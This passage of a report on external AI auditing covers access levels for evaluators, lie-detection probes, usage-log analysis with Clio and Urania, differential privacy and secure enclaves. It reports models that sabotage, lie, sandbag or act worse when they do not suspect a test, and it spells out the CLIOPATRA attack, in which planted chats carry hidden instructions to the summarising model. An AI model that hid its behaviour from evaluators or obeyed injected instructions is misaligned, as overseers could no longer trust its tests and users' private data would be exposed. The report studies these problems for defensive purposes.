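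The result is partly due to the agent, which often tried a useful tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation and struggled to tell relevant evidence from noise. A human team might have learned more from the same internals. The best black-box tools also needed more than a chat window, because they had the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. A developer that wants evaluators to work from the model's outputs alone would have to permit these uses.

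If a model makes no effort to hide, transcripts can be enough. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher received about 2,100 automated test transcripts for each of five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage its work. He classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated summary alone would have caught only one saboteur, because averaging hid the damning examples. The test prompts also had to resemble Anthropic's internal work, where most of the sabotage occurred, so an outside evaluator would need to know what such work looks like.

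### What access, data and computing power each contribute

Most arguments about access leave out the evaluator's other resources. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together: access to the model (ℓ), data (n, the number of queries or transcripts) and compute (p, the size of the evaluator's own program). They used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task, in place of a human evaluator.

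For each combination r = (ℓ, n, p), Goyal and colleagues recorded P(r), the best score any of their probe designs achieved. Contour lines join combinations with equal scores. If the same line passes through a point with much access and little data and a point with little access and much data, data can replace access at that score. They call such resources fungible.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
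|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Tell whether the developer reported the real response to a query or the response to a different input | Tell whether a reply is a lie |
| Models examined | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, logit, three hidden layers | Prediction, logit, three hidden layers | Reply text, token probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
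| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | The first hidden layer that the probe could see |

A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a model's input and its output, and access to it means access to its activations. Goyal and colleagues gave access to the layers in order, starting with the one nearest the output.

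In the fairness task, more access made little difference, cutting the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which anyone can measure with enough queries.

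The manipulation task resembles a worry from the previous section, that a developer might answer the evaluator's queries with something other than the model's real response. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that a probe finds a random manipulated response more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With access only to predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had. Adding the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model. Full access therefore gave an average of only about 0.69, so internals made manipulation easier to detect, but detection was still far from certain. A secure enclave that could prove which input it had processed might show whether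 a response had been manipulated without revealing any internals to the evaluator.

The lie-detection task comes closest to the institute's second question. The probes were trained on transcripts in which the models had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 when trained on all 3,000 transcripts.

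| Average AUROC in lie detection | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data therefore almost made up for the missing layer. How well extra data could replace access also varied between models. With reply text alone, the score ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral was the only one of the four models on which more data could fully make up for missing hidden layers, and also the only one on which deeper layers kept helping. A regulator that based its access requirement on tests of Gemma would probably require too little access to Mistral.

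The signal that contributed most to the result was also small. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens in a reply and compressed them to 256 numbers per layer. An evaluator could run this kind of test without seeing the full activations.

These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, which matters directly for the biology test, a model changed its usual answer when the situation suggested that the answer could do harm. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on these lies, scoring 0.49 and 0.47. More training data slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lie, and for some kinds more access did too, possibly because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the first kind. An institute that bought a lie detector with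 excellent published results could therefore miss the behaviour it was looking for.

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, which have little in common with a commercial language model. The third used language models, but only open-weight ones with benchmark data. All the probes learned from examples with known answers, whereas an evaluator of a closed model rarely knows for certain which replies are lies. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs, so an evaluator should usually expect worse results. Another method might do better with the same resources, so P(r) is a lower limit.

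A probe is also a poor substitute for a team of investigators, who can follow up a strange answer, read documents and change their minds about what to look for. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, or the freedom to choose each question based on the last answer. Their finding that extra layers add little is therefore compatible with the result of the auditing game, where the successful team had weights and training data and did not know in advance what it was looking for.

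### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its case on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark have all sometimes written in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which anyone who can read the reasoning will notice. But when Anthropic examined the activations of another model, Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

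A model's awareness that it is being tested can change the outcome of the test. Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

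Apollo concludes that evaluators should have, at minimum, access to the model's raw written reasoning, fine-tuning, a version with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the activations. If a developer can suppress test awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule adapts as methods change, but it would be of little help where a developer has never run the relevant test itself.

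Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for the leading developers before release and could offer more with greater access. Three of its staff also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, so the two arguments are not fully independent. These concerns apply less to the measurements, because OpenAI took part in one set and Anthropic made the others on its own models.

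The experiments do not support everything Apollo concludes from them, though. Apollo tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, but the experiments show only that it affected some results in some models. The 6.5% figure also depends on tools that interpret activations, and the lie-detection results show that such tools can fail on unfamiliar cases. Not every experiment required access to internals. The work on o3 needed only an interface for editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API does not offer but which reveals much less than activations would.

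### Matching the question to the access

Derived signals are results that someone calculates from a model's internals, such as a token probability or a probe's score. They give more access than replies alone but less than full internals. The table gives the least access that, on this evidence, could produce a useful answer to each question.

| Safety question | Least useful access | What could still go wrong |
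|---|---|---|
| Does the released product give ordinary users dangerous biology help? | Replies, with the safeguards on | Nobody tries the prompt that works |
| What could a determined user get from the model? | Replies from a helpful-only version, plus fine-tuning | Elicitation falls short, or the model holds back |
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Replies, in large numbers | The queries don't resemble real use |
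| Does the model openly work against its users? | Transcripts of realistic tasks, with the written reasoning | The model conceals its behaviour |
| How likely is one specific dangerous answer? | Derived signals: token probabilities | The model gives the same help in other words |
| Does the model lie or hold back in a known way? | Derived signals: probe scores from at least one hidden layer | The probe misses unfamiliar kinds of lie |
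| Does the model behave worse when it does not suspect a test? | An interface for editing its reasoning or suppressing test awareness | The change has other effects on behaviour |
| Does the model have a hidden aim that nobody has yet described? | Freedom to explore full internals, and the training data | The investigators misread what they find |
| Did a correction remove a fault or only hide it? | The versions before and after, fine-tuning and activations | The fault returns in a situation that nobody tested |

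The last two rows have weaker evidence than the others. The row on hidden aims relies mainly on one game, and the row on correction relies on the reasoning of Casper and colleagues. Some questions concern events that no new test can reproduce. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues note, so records of the agents' actions mattered more.

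Derived signals are enough when the evaluator can say beforehand what it wants to measure. The two sides can then agree on a calculation, and the developer needs to release only the result. An evaluator searching for a model's unknown aim cannot specify the calculation in advance, because where it looks next depends on what it has already found. It has to explore, which makes the developer's secrets much harder to protect.

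Exploration also takes time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was hardly enough time to train new probes and check them on several kinds of lie, even if Anthropic had given them access to every layer.

An evaluator could save effort by starting with the model's replies and asking for more access only when something looks wrong. UK AISI tests in a similar way, running quick automated tests first and following up with longer expert work if the results are worrying or surprising. This is reasonable for capability, where a high score in the first round is a clear signal to continue. It works badly for a model that recognises tests, because the model may pass the first round and never trigger the second. Apollo Research therefore wants developers to provide activations by default wherever an evaluator could reasonably suspect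 sandbagging or test awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being tested.

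## Studying usage records that stay with the developer

If a model recognises when it is being tested, usage records may be better evidence of how it behaves than another test. The records show what the model did for people using it for their own purposes, and what some of those people tried to make it do.

### What the records contain

Some misuse is visible only across many users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic noticed many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts were an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. The records also showed safety filter errors that an evaluator writing test questions would probably not have thought to test. The filters often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text, and they flagged harmless job applications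 and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Usage records are even more important for agents, as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed. An agent can do harm through a long series of steps that testers did not anticipate. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it studied a large sample of computer-use sessions because it could not foresee every way they might go wrong.

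Usage records are also the most personal data a developer holds. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing relationships, and programmers paste in the keys to their companies' systems. When Anthropic checked 5,000 Claude conversations, about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. Competitors could use the records to find out who a developer's customers are. Data-protection law limits what the developer may pass on. Even keeping the records carries some risk, because courts can order the developer to release chat logs.

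### Sending the question to the data

In remote querying, the researcher sends code to run on the developer's records and receives only the answer. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes how this works in PySyft, OpenMined's free software. Beers and Toner describe what the researcher and the developer each do.

1. The owner loads the records into a server in its own cloud account.
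2. The owner gives the researcher mock data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. The researcher writes an analysis in Python, a common programming language, and tries it out on the mock data. This shows whether the code runs but says nothing about the real answer.
4. The researcher submits the code with an explanation of the question.
5. The owner's staff read the code and approve or reject it. They would reject, for example, a line that printed out whole conversations.
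6. The server runs the approved code on the real records.
7. The researcher receives the result, to which the software can add noise so that it gives away little about any one person.

The researcher does not have to travel to the developer's offices, and can write a new analysis instead of choosing from those the developer's API supports. However, the owner sees the researcher's question and code. An institute that wanted to hide how it recognises dangerous help with biology would need further protection. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was working on a way to keep the researcher's code private as well.

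The first real use came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online companies. It formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. Its members promised to examine whether their algorithms steer users towards extremist material. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study its recommendation algorithm through PySyft. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. They never saw the data, and Dailymotion avoided the long legal review that sharing it would have required.

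The pilot showed that the procedure works on a company's real records, but the question was mild, the answer suited the company, and the pilot did not cover the extremist material that had prompted the project. Only four outside researchers took part, across Dailymotion and LinkedIn. According to the case study, PySyft was not yet ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help.

Dailymotion's data were also easier to analyse than conversations. Each video already had a score for suggestiveness, so the code only had to compare two columns of numbers. Chat logs don't come with a label for dangerous biology help, so a person or program has to read and label each conversation before the institute can count such cases.

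### Refused questions and missing records

Since the owner can refuse any question, researchers who hope for a second project have a reason to ask questions it will like. If the owner had to publish the questions it refused, outsiders could at least see which subjects it avoided.

The developer could also mislead the institute by deleting records before the code runs. If it deleted every conversation in which the model helped someone with a pathogen, the institute's code would run correctly on the rest and return zero. Beers and Toner leave protection against deleted logs to future versions of the software. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a record. This would reveal later deletions, but it cannot prove that the developer logged everything to begin with. The institute could test for that by holding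 some conversations through ordinary customer accounts and checking whether a query finds them.

Usage records can be incomplete even when the developer acts in good faith. The results published by Tamkin and colleagues exclude all of Anthropic's business customers, and customers with zero retention leave no lasting records. An agent that caused damage inside a company could therefore easily be missing from the data.

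### Clio: a model reads, people see groups

Anthropic addresses the labelling problem with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. An AI model reads the conversations, and the analyst sees only descriptions of large groups of them.

First, a small model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to use at most two sentences and leave out names and other identifying details. A second program converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the answers. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model then reads 50 answers from each remaining group, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short description. Finally, a model checks the descriptions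 and removes any that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude invent 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second invented set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to poorer test data and overlapping categories. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate.

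The privacy test followed the 5,000 conversations through the system. The share with identifying details fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% in the individual summaries, and to none in the group descriptions. A model also made these judgements. It had scored 98% on 1,237 trial examples, but Anthropic had produced about half of those by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions. Such examples are a fair test of whether the model notices a name or an address, but a weaker test of whether it notices when several ordinary details together identify someone.

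Anthropic's own safety team uses Clio with the minimum group sizes and the final check switched off, and a few authorised employees can trace a group back to individual accounts. Anthropic found the spam network with this less protected version, which outsiders do not get.

### The first outside studies

When Tamkin and colleagues described Clio in 2024, only Anthropic could use it on Claude's records. In 2026 the company ran a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. Anthropic (2026) believes the pilot produced the first independent public studies of an AI company's own usage data.

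Each research group designed its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received descriptions and counts but no conversations. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the work for risks to user privacy, material that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information and inaccuracies. The groups could otherwise publish what they liked.

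The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Oxford's early results linked Claude's refusals and disagreements to pushback from users. METR is using records from Claude Code, a programming agent, to estimate how much time such agents save. Its preliminary figures suggest that newer models save more. METR hopes to use this work to learn how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters for safety. None of the three groups set out to measure dangerous help from AI or severe failures by agents.

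An institute that tried this could get a wrong answer from a badly worded question without anyone noticing, because nobody outside the developer could read the conversations behind a result. The three groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when run on Claude's records. Anthropic withheld one whole set of Oxford's results because it suspected this problem.

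Clio's descriptions also tend to exaggerate. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary legal guidance being described as "uncredentialed legal advice". The company advises against using these groups to estimate how common a harm is, and instead recommends multiple-choice questions with a "nothing notable" option. The 2024 accuracy figures cover the subject of a conversation, but not judgements about how the model behaved, which the institute's second question, about behaviour under test, requires.

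Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly where a description explained how users had got around its safeguards. Publishing those descriptions could help others do the same, but they are the part of the data that an institute studying the biology filter would most want to see.

### Recognising people without their names

Removing names does not make a text anonymous, because someone may still work out whom it describes from the remaining details. This is called re-identification. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and a record describes a 47-year-old woman with a symptom that one person in a thousand has. If one user in 80 is that age and half are women, about six users fit (1,000,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/1,000). A neighbour who knows one more fact about the woman may be able to identify her.

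Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations before the system ran, which the specialists at Imperial had not tried. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. This example assumes that Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

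1. The attacker writes 49 nearly identical chats that mention the known details, so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's real conversation.
2. If it does, the group has exactly 50 members and survives. If not, Clio discards the planted chats.
3. Each planted chat also contains hidden instructions telling the summarising model to mention the illness.
4. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known details and reads off the illness.

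Annamalai and colleagues ran this attack against their own copy of Clio, which they built with each of four model families in turn. They invented 100 medical conversations as targets and mixed them with 1,000 chats from WildChat. Guessing the illness from the known details alone succeeded 22% of the time.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Targets for which the attacker named an illness from the description | Share of those that were right |
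|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The 17% figure is closest to Anthropic's real system, whose instructions the company wrote for Claude. Larger samples protected people better. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share fell from 26% in a sample of 1,000 chats to 2% in a sample of 100,000.

Anthropic considers the attack impractical because it announces a study's dates only afterwards and samples at random from an enormous number of conversations. A rough calculation supports this. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker has to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation still has only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design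 in advance, and that criminals already send huge numbers of automated chats. Neither point makes the sample more likely to include a particular person's conversation. The danger would be greater in a small study, or if the attacker did not mind which of many people was exposed.

Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They ran Clio's final privacy check on the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness. It flagged none and gave more than half the best possible score. The checking model's output explained that age, gender and common symptoms identify nobody, which is true of each detail separately. Whether this is a failure depends partly on the definition of "private", since Clio's instructions list names and addresses but not illnesses. However, Tamkin and colleagues promised to protect anything that could identify even a small group.

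Kairouz works at Google and helped design its alternative to Clio, so he has some stake in the comparison. Annamalai and colleagues did not attack the systems that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use for similar studies, though they expect weaknesses there too. OpenAI's system sorts conversations under fixed labels and publishes only totals covering at least 100 users. Fixed labels reduce the risk of a description disclosing private information, but researchers cannot use them to discover a kind of misuse that has no label.

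### The mathematics of differential privacy

Clio's privacy protection depends on how well its models follow instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result.

Take two sets of records, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

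Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance that this limit fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing a record can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

For a simple count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If one person can add at most k to the count, noise of scale k/ε protects that person's whole contribution. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−tε/k). Setting this to 5% gives

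t = (k/ε) × ln 20 ≈ 3k/ε

Suppose the institute asks in how many sessions an agent deleted files that the user wanted to keep. With ε = 1 and one record per person, the added noise changes the count by at most about 3 in 95% of cases. If one person may contribute up to 50 records, that limit rises to about 150.

| True number of sessions | Likely answer, one record per person | Likely answer, up to 50 records per person |
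|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 39,997 to 40,003 | 39,850 to 40,150 |
| 400 | 397 to 403 | 250 to 550 |
| 4 | 1 to 7 | −146 to 154 |

The noise hardly matters when a failure is common, but it can be larger than the true count when a failure is rare. If the result is −90, for example, the institute learns only that the true count is small.

Heavy users are the norm with agents. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A study that kept one session per person would need to add only a little noise, but it would discard about 165,000 sessions, perhaps including one in which the agent did damage.

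Asking several questions means adding more noise to each answer, because their ε values add up and the owner limits the total. PySyft calls this limit the "privacy budget". An owner with a budget of 1 could permit ten questions at 0.1 each. Every answer would then carry ten times as much noise as the answer to a single question that used the whole budget, or about 30 either way even with one record per person. A researcher who needs to explore the data will use up the budget quickly.

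### Urania: Clio with a guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system like Clio that satisfies this definition. All of them work at Google.

| Step | Clio | Urania |
|---|---|---|
| Forming groups | Ordinary clustering | Clustering with added noise, which returns only the centre of each group |
| Small groups | Drops those below a minimum | Adds noise to each group's size, then drops those below a minimum |
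| Finding what a group has in common | A model reads summaries of sample conversations | A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and noisy counts decide which keywords stay |
| Writing the description | From the summaries | From the keywords alone |

Urania's privacy guarantee does not depend on the model that writes the descriptions at the end. That model receives only keywords that have already been through the noise step, and further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee. Hidden instructions in a planted chat never reach the model.

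Urania's privacy protection loses detail. One user in the test data asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The version without privacy protection filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. With the weakest protection Liu and colleagues tried, Urania covered 72% of the topics the unprotected version found. With the strongest, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to about 300. When another model compared the two sets of descriptions, it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, but this means little because both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

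The weak setting that kept most of the topics also gave a weak privacy guarantee. Its total ε across all steps is 17, which means that including one conversation could make a given result up to 24 million times as likely. The strongest setting has a total ε of 5, for a factor of about 148. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may achieve far less. Liu and colleagues tested a simple attack that tried to tell whether one sensitive conversation was among 100. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected version, where 0.5 is chance. Because the attack barely worked even without protection, the test provides little evidence of how well Urania protects conversations.

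Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test. With ε at 25, the illnesses their attacker read from the descriptions were correct in only 15% to 51% of cases, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated illness into the description. With ε at 50, the range rose to between 58% and 100%. The noise evidently helps in practice even at settings where the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless, but it helps less as ε rises.

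Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, not a person, so someone who discusses the same illness in 50 conversations gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues list this as an open problem. *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with other methods that have formal guarantees, and points out that most such methods publish a separate noisy count for each attribute, so they don't show how often attributes occur together. The institute might learn how many conversations concerned biology and how many ended in a refusal, but not how many biology conversations ended in a refusal.

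Anyone can run Urania's published method on their own data, and *SHIP* did so with its own version. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Urania as a tool that Google's own researchers use to study what people ask Google's models, including requests for images. Google has not announced a pilot like Anthropic's that would let outsiders study these records.

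### Rare and severe incidents

More computing power or better models could improve Urania's descriptions, but they could not make it report a single incident reliably. Suppose the institute thinks there is a 50% chance that one user received working instructions for a pathogen. With ε = 1, a differentially private answer can multiply the odds by at most 2.7, so the institute can be at most about 73% sure that it happened. Differential privacy requires this limit because a result that revealed the incident would depend heavily on one person's record.

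Clio also misses rare cases, for the simpler reason that a group of one never reaches the minimum size. Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Losing rare cases matters little for a question such as which tasks people hand over to agents, but in the institute's biology question, one case in ten million conversations could be the most important finding.

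Remote querying without noise could find such a case. The institute's code would search every conversation for signs of pathogen work, and the developer would release the matches with personal details removed. This has the weaknesses of redaction, and it lets the developer choose which evidence against its own product to release. Otherwise, somebody has to read the unredacted conversation. A few of Anthropic's safety staff are allowed to do that, but the researchers in the pilot could not.

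## Secure enclaves and how outsiders verify them

A program can often read the confidential material instead of a person. It runs inside a secure enclave, which hides the weights from the institute and the questions from the developer. Because neither side can look inside the enclave, each needs another way to find out which program is running there.

### From the factory to the signed report

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enclave provides this evidence. For the institute's test, the steps are as follows.

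1. When the chip maker produces a processor, it burns secret numbers into it that no other chip has. The processor derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. No software can read this key, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops. Data-centre staff who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.
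3. The software starts in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. Before each layer starts the next, it calculates the next layer's hash, or cryptographic fingerprint.
4. The processor signs a report containing these hashes, along with a public key that the enclave has just created for receiving encrypted data.
5. The institute checks the signature and compares each hash with the value it expects. It also checks that the report contains a random number, called a nonce, that it sent with its request.
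6. If everything matches, the institute sends its questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The developer makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

Many chips combine the hashes into one running value. With H as the hash function, each layer updates it like this:

new value = H(old value, H(next layer))

The final value therefore depends on every layer and on their order.

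If the developer adds a line to the test program that saves each question to a disk the developer can read, the program's hash changes, and so does the running value. The institute sees the mismatch and doesn't send its questions. The developer can't load another layer to restore the running value, because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash. It also can't reuse a report from an earlier run of the original program, because that report would contain the wrong nonce. If the developer starts an enclave with the original program to get a valid report, it still can't read the questions on a different machine, because the institute encrypts them with the key in the report and only that enclave can decrypt them.

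### Rebuilding the software from its source

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular file, but it doesn't show what the file does. If the developer gave the institute a program that copied the questions, along with its hash, the check would still succeed. The institute therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the expected hash.

Two people who build ordinary software from the same source can get different hashes, because the finished file often includes incidental details such as the time of the build. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone gets an identical file. The institute can rebuild the program itself or leave this to someone it trusts. Every honest rebuild gives the same hash, so a single person can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch.

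Readers of the source code also have to check that nobody can change the program after the processor signs the report. If the operating system accepted remote logins, an administrator could alter the test. Enclave software therefore leaves out support for remote login, keyboards and screens, and restricts what programs can send out.

### What both sides still have to trust

| What one has to trust | What could go wrong | What limits the risk |
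|---|---|---|
| The chip maker protects the chips' secrets and its own certification keys | Anyone who obtained them could sign false reports | The maker can withdraw certificates, once it knows |
| The chip's built-in firmware, whose source is secret | A flaw or back door could expose the enclave's memory | Every customer gets the same firmware, and users can reject old versions |
| The attested code does what its readers think it does | A bug could release questions or weights along with the results | Other people can inspect public source code |
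| The data-centre operator and the chip maker do not collude | Together they could read the memory and sign a false report | Discovery would damage the chip maker's business |

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which work alongside a main processor. Each chip produces a signed report, so both sides usually have to trust two chip makers, such as Intel and NVIDIA.

### Privacy from the operator and privacy between two users

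Chip makers designed enclaves for a customer who rents a computer and doesn't want its owner to see the data. That customer chooses the program, so they have no reason to distrust it. In the institute's test, two users share the enclave, and either might supply a program that takes the other's secrets.

Trask, Messing and colleagues explain the difference with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their balances. They could write a short program that compares two numbers, announces the richer person and deletes everything. Because the program isn't secret, both could read the source and check that the enclave was running it before entering their balances.

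In a test of a commercial model, parts of the programs may be secret too. The developer's code can reveal the model's architecture, and the other program can reveal how the institute scores answers. OpenMined's software lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. The other side can then be fairly confident that the hidden code sends nothing out, without knowing what it calculates.

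The hidden code can still influence the result, though. A dishonest evaluator could write scoring code that hides pieces of the weights in the decimal places of its scores. The two sides therefore need limits on what leaves the enclave (egress control), for example a rule that it releases only one rounded percentage. Rewriting a commercial model's code so that it uses only listed operations also takes a lot of work. Google did not finish this for its pilot with Gemini, and the evaluator accepted that it could not check all of the code.

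### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, describes a three-step method for using enclaves both for the test and for the product that customers use afterwards.

In the optional **preparation** step, the developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which quantises it, storing the weights with less precision to save memory. The enclave then signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.

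The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the questions for the audit. The auditor and the developer then check an enclave's report and send the enclave their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It releases a single overall result and signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

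The model also runs in an enclave when customers use it. Before accepting any prompts, the enclave fetches the audit statement from the log, calculates the hash of the model it has received, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the statement. A customer checks the enclave's report and sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, prompt, reply and audit result.

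The last step addresses the risk that a developer submits a cautious model for testing and sells a different one. It also gives customers evidence they could take to a regulator. If a model that had passed the institute's biology test gave a customer instructions for making a pathogen, the customer could prove that the audited model had written them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service that runs on CPUs without a GPU. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and reduced its weights to 4 bits each. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarising task and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). They also ran the same 4-bit model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU for comparison.

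| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a model answer (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

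The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% but roughly doubled the cost, because part of the rented machine had to stay outside it to run the enclave. Most of the disadvantage came from not having a GPU, which was about 110 times as fast as the enclave. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the prices they list give about 48 times. The lower figure matches the four-core run without an enclave.

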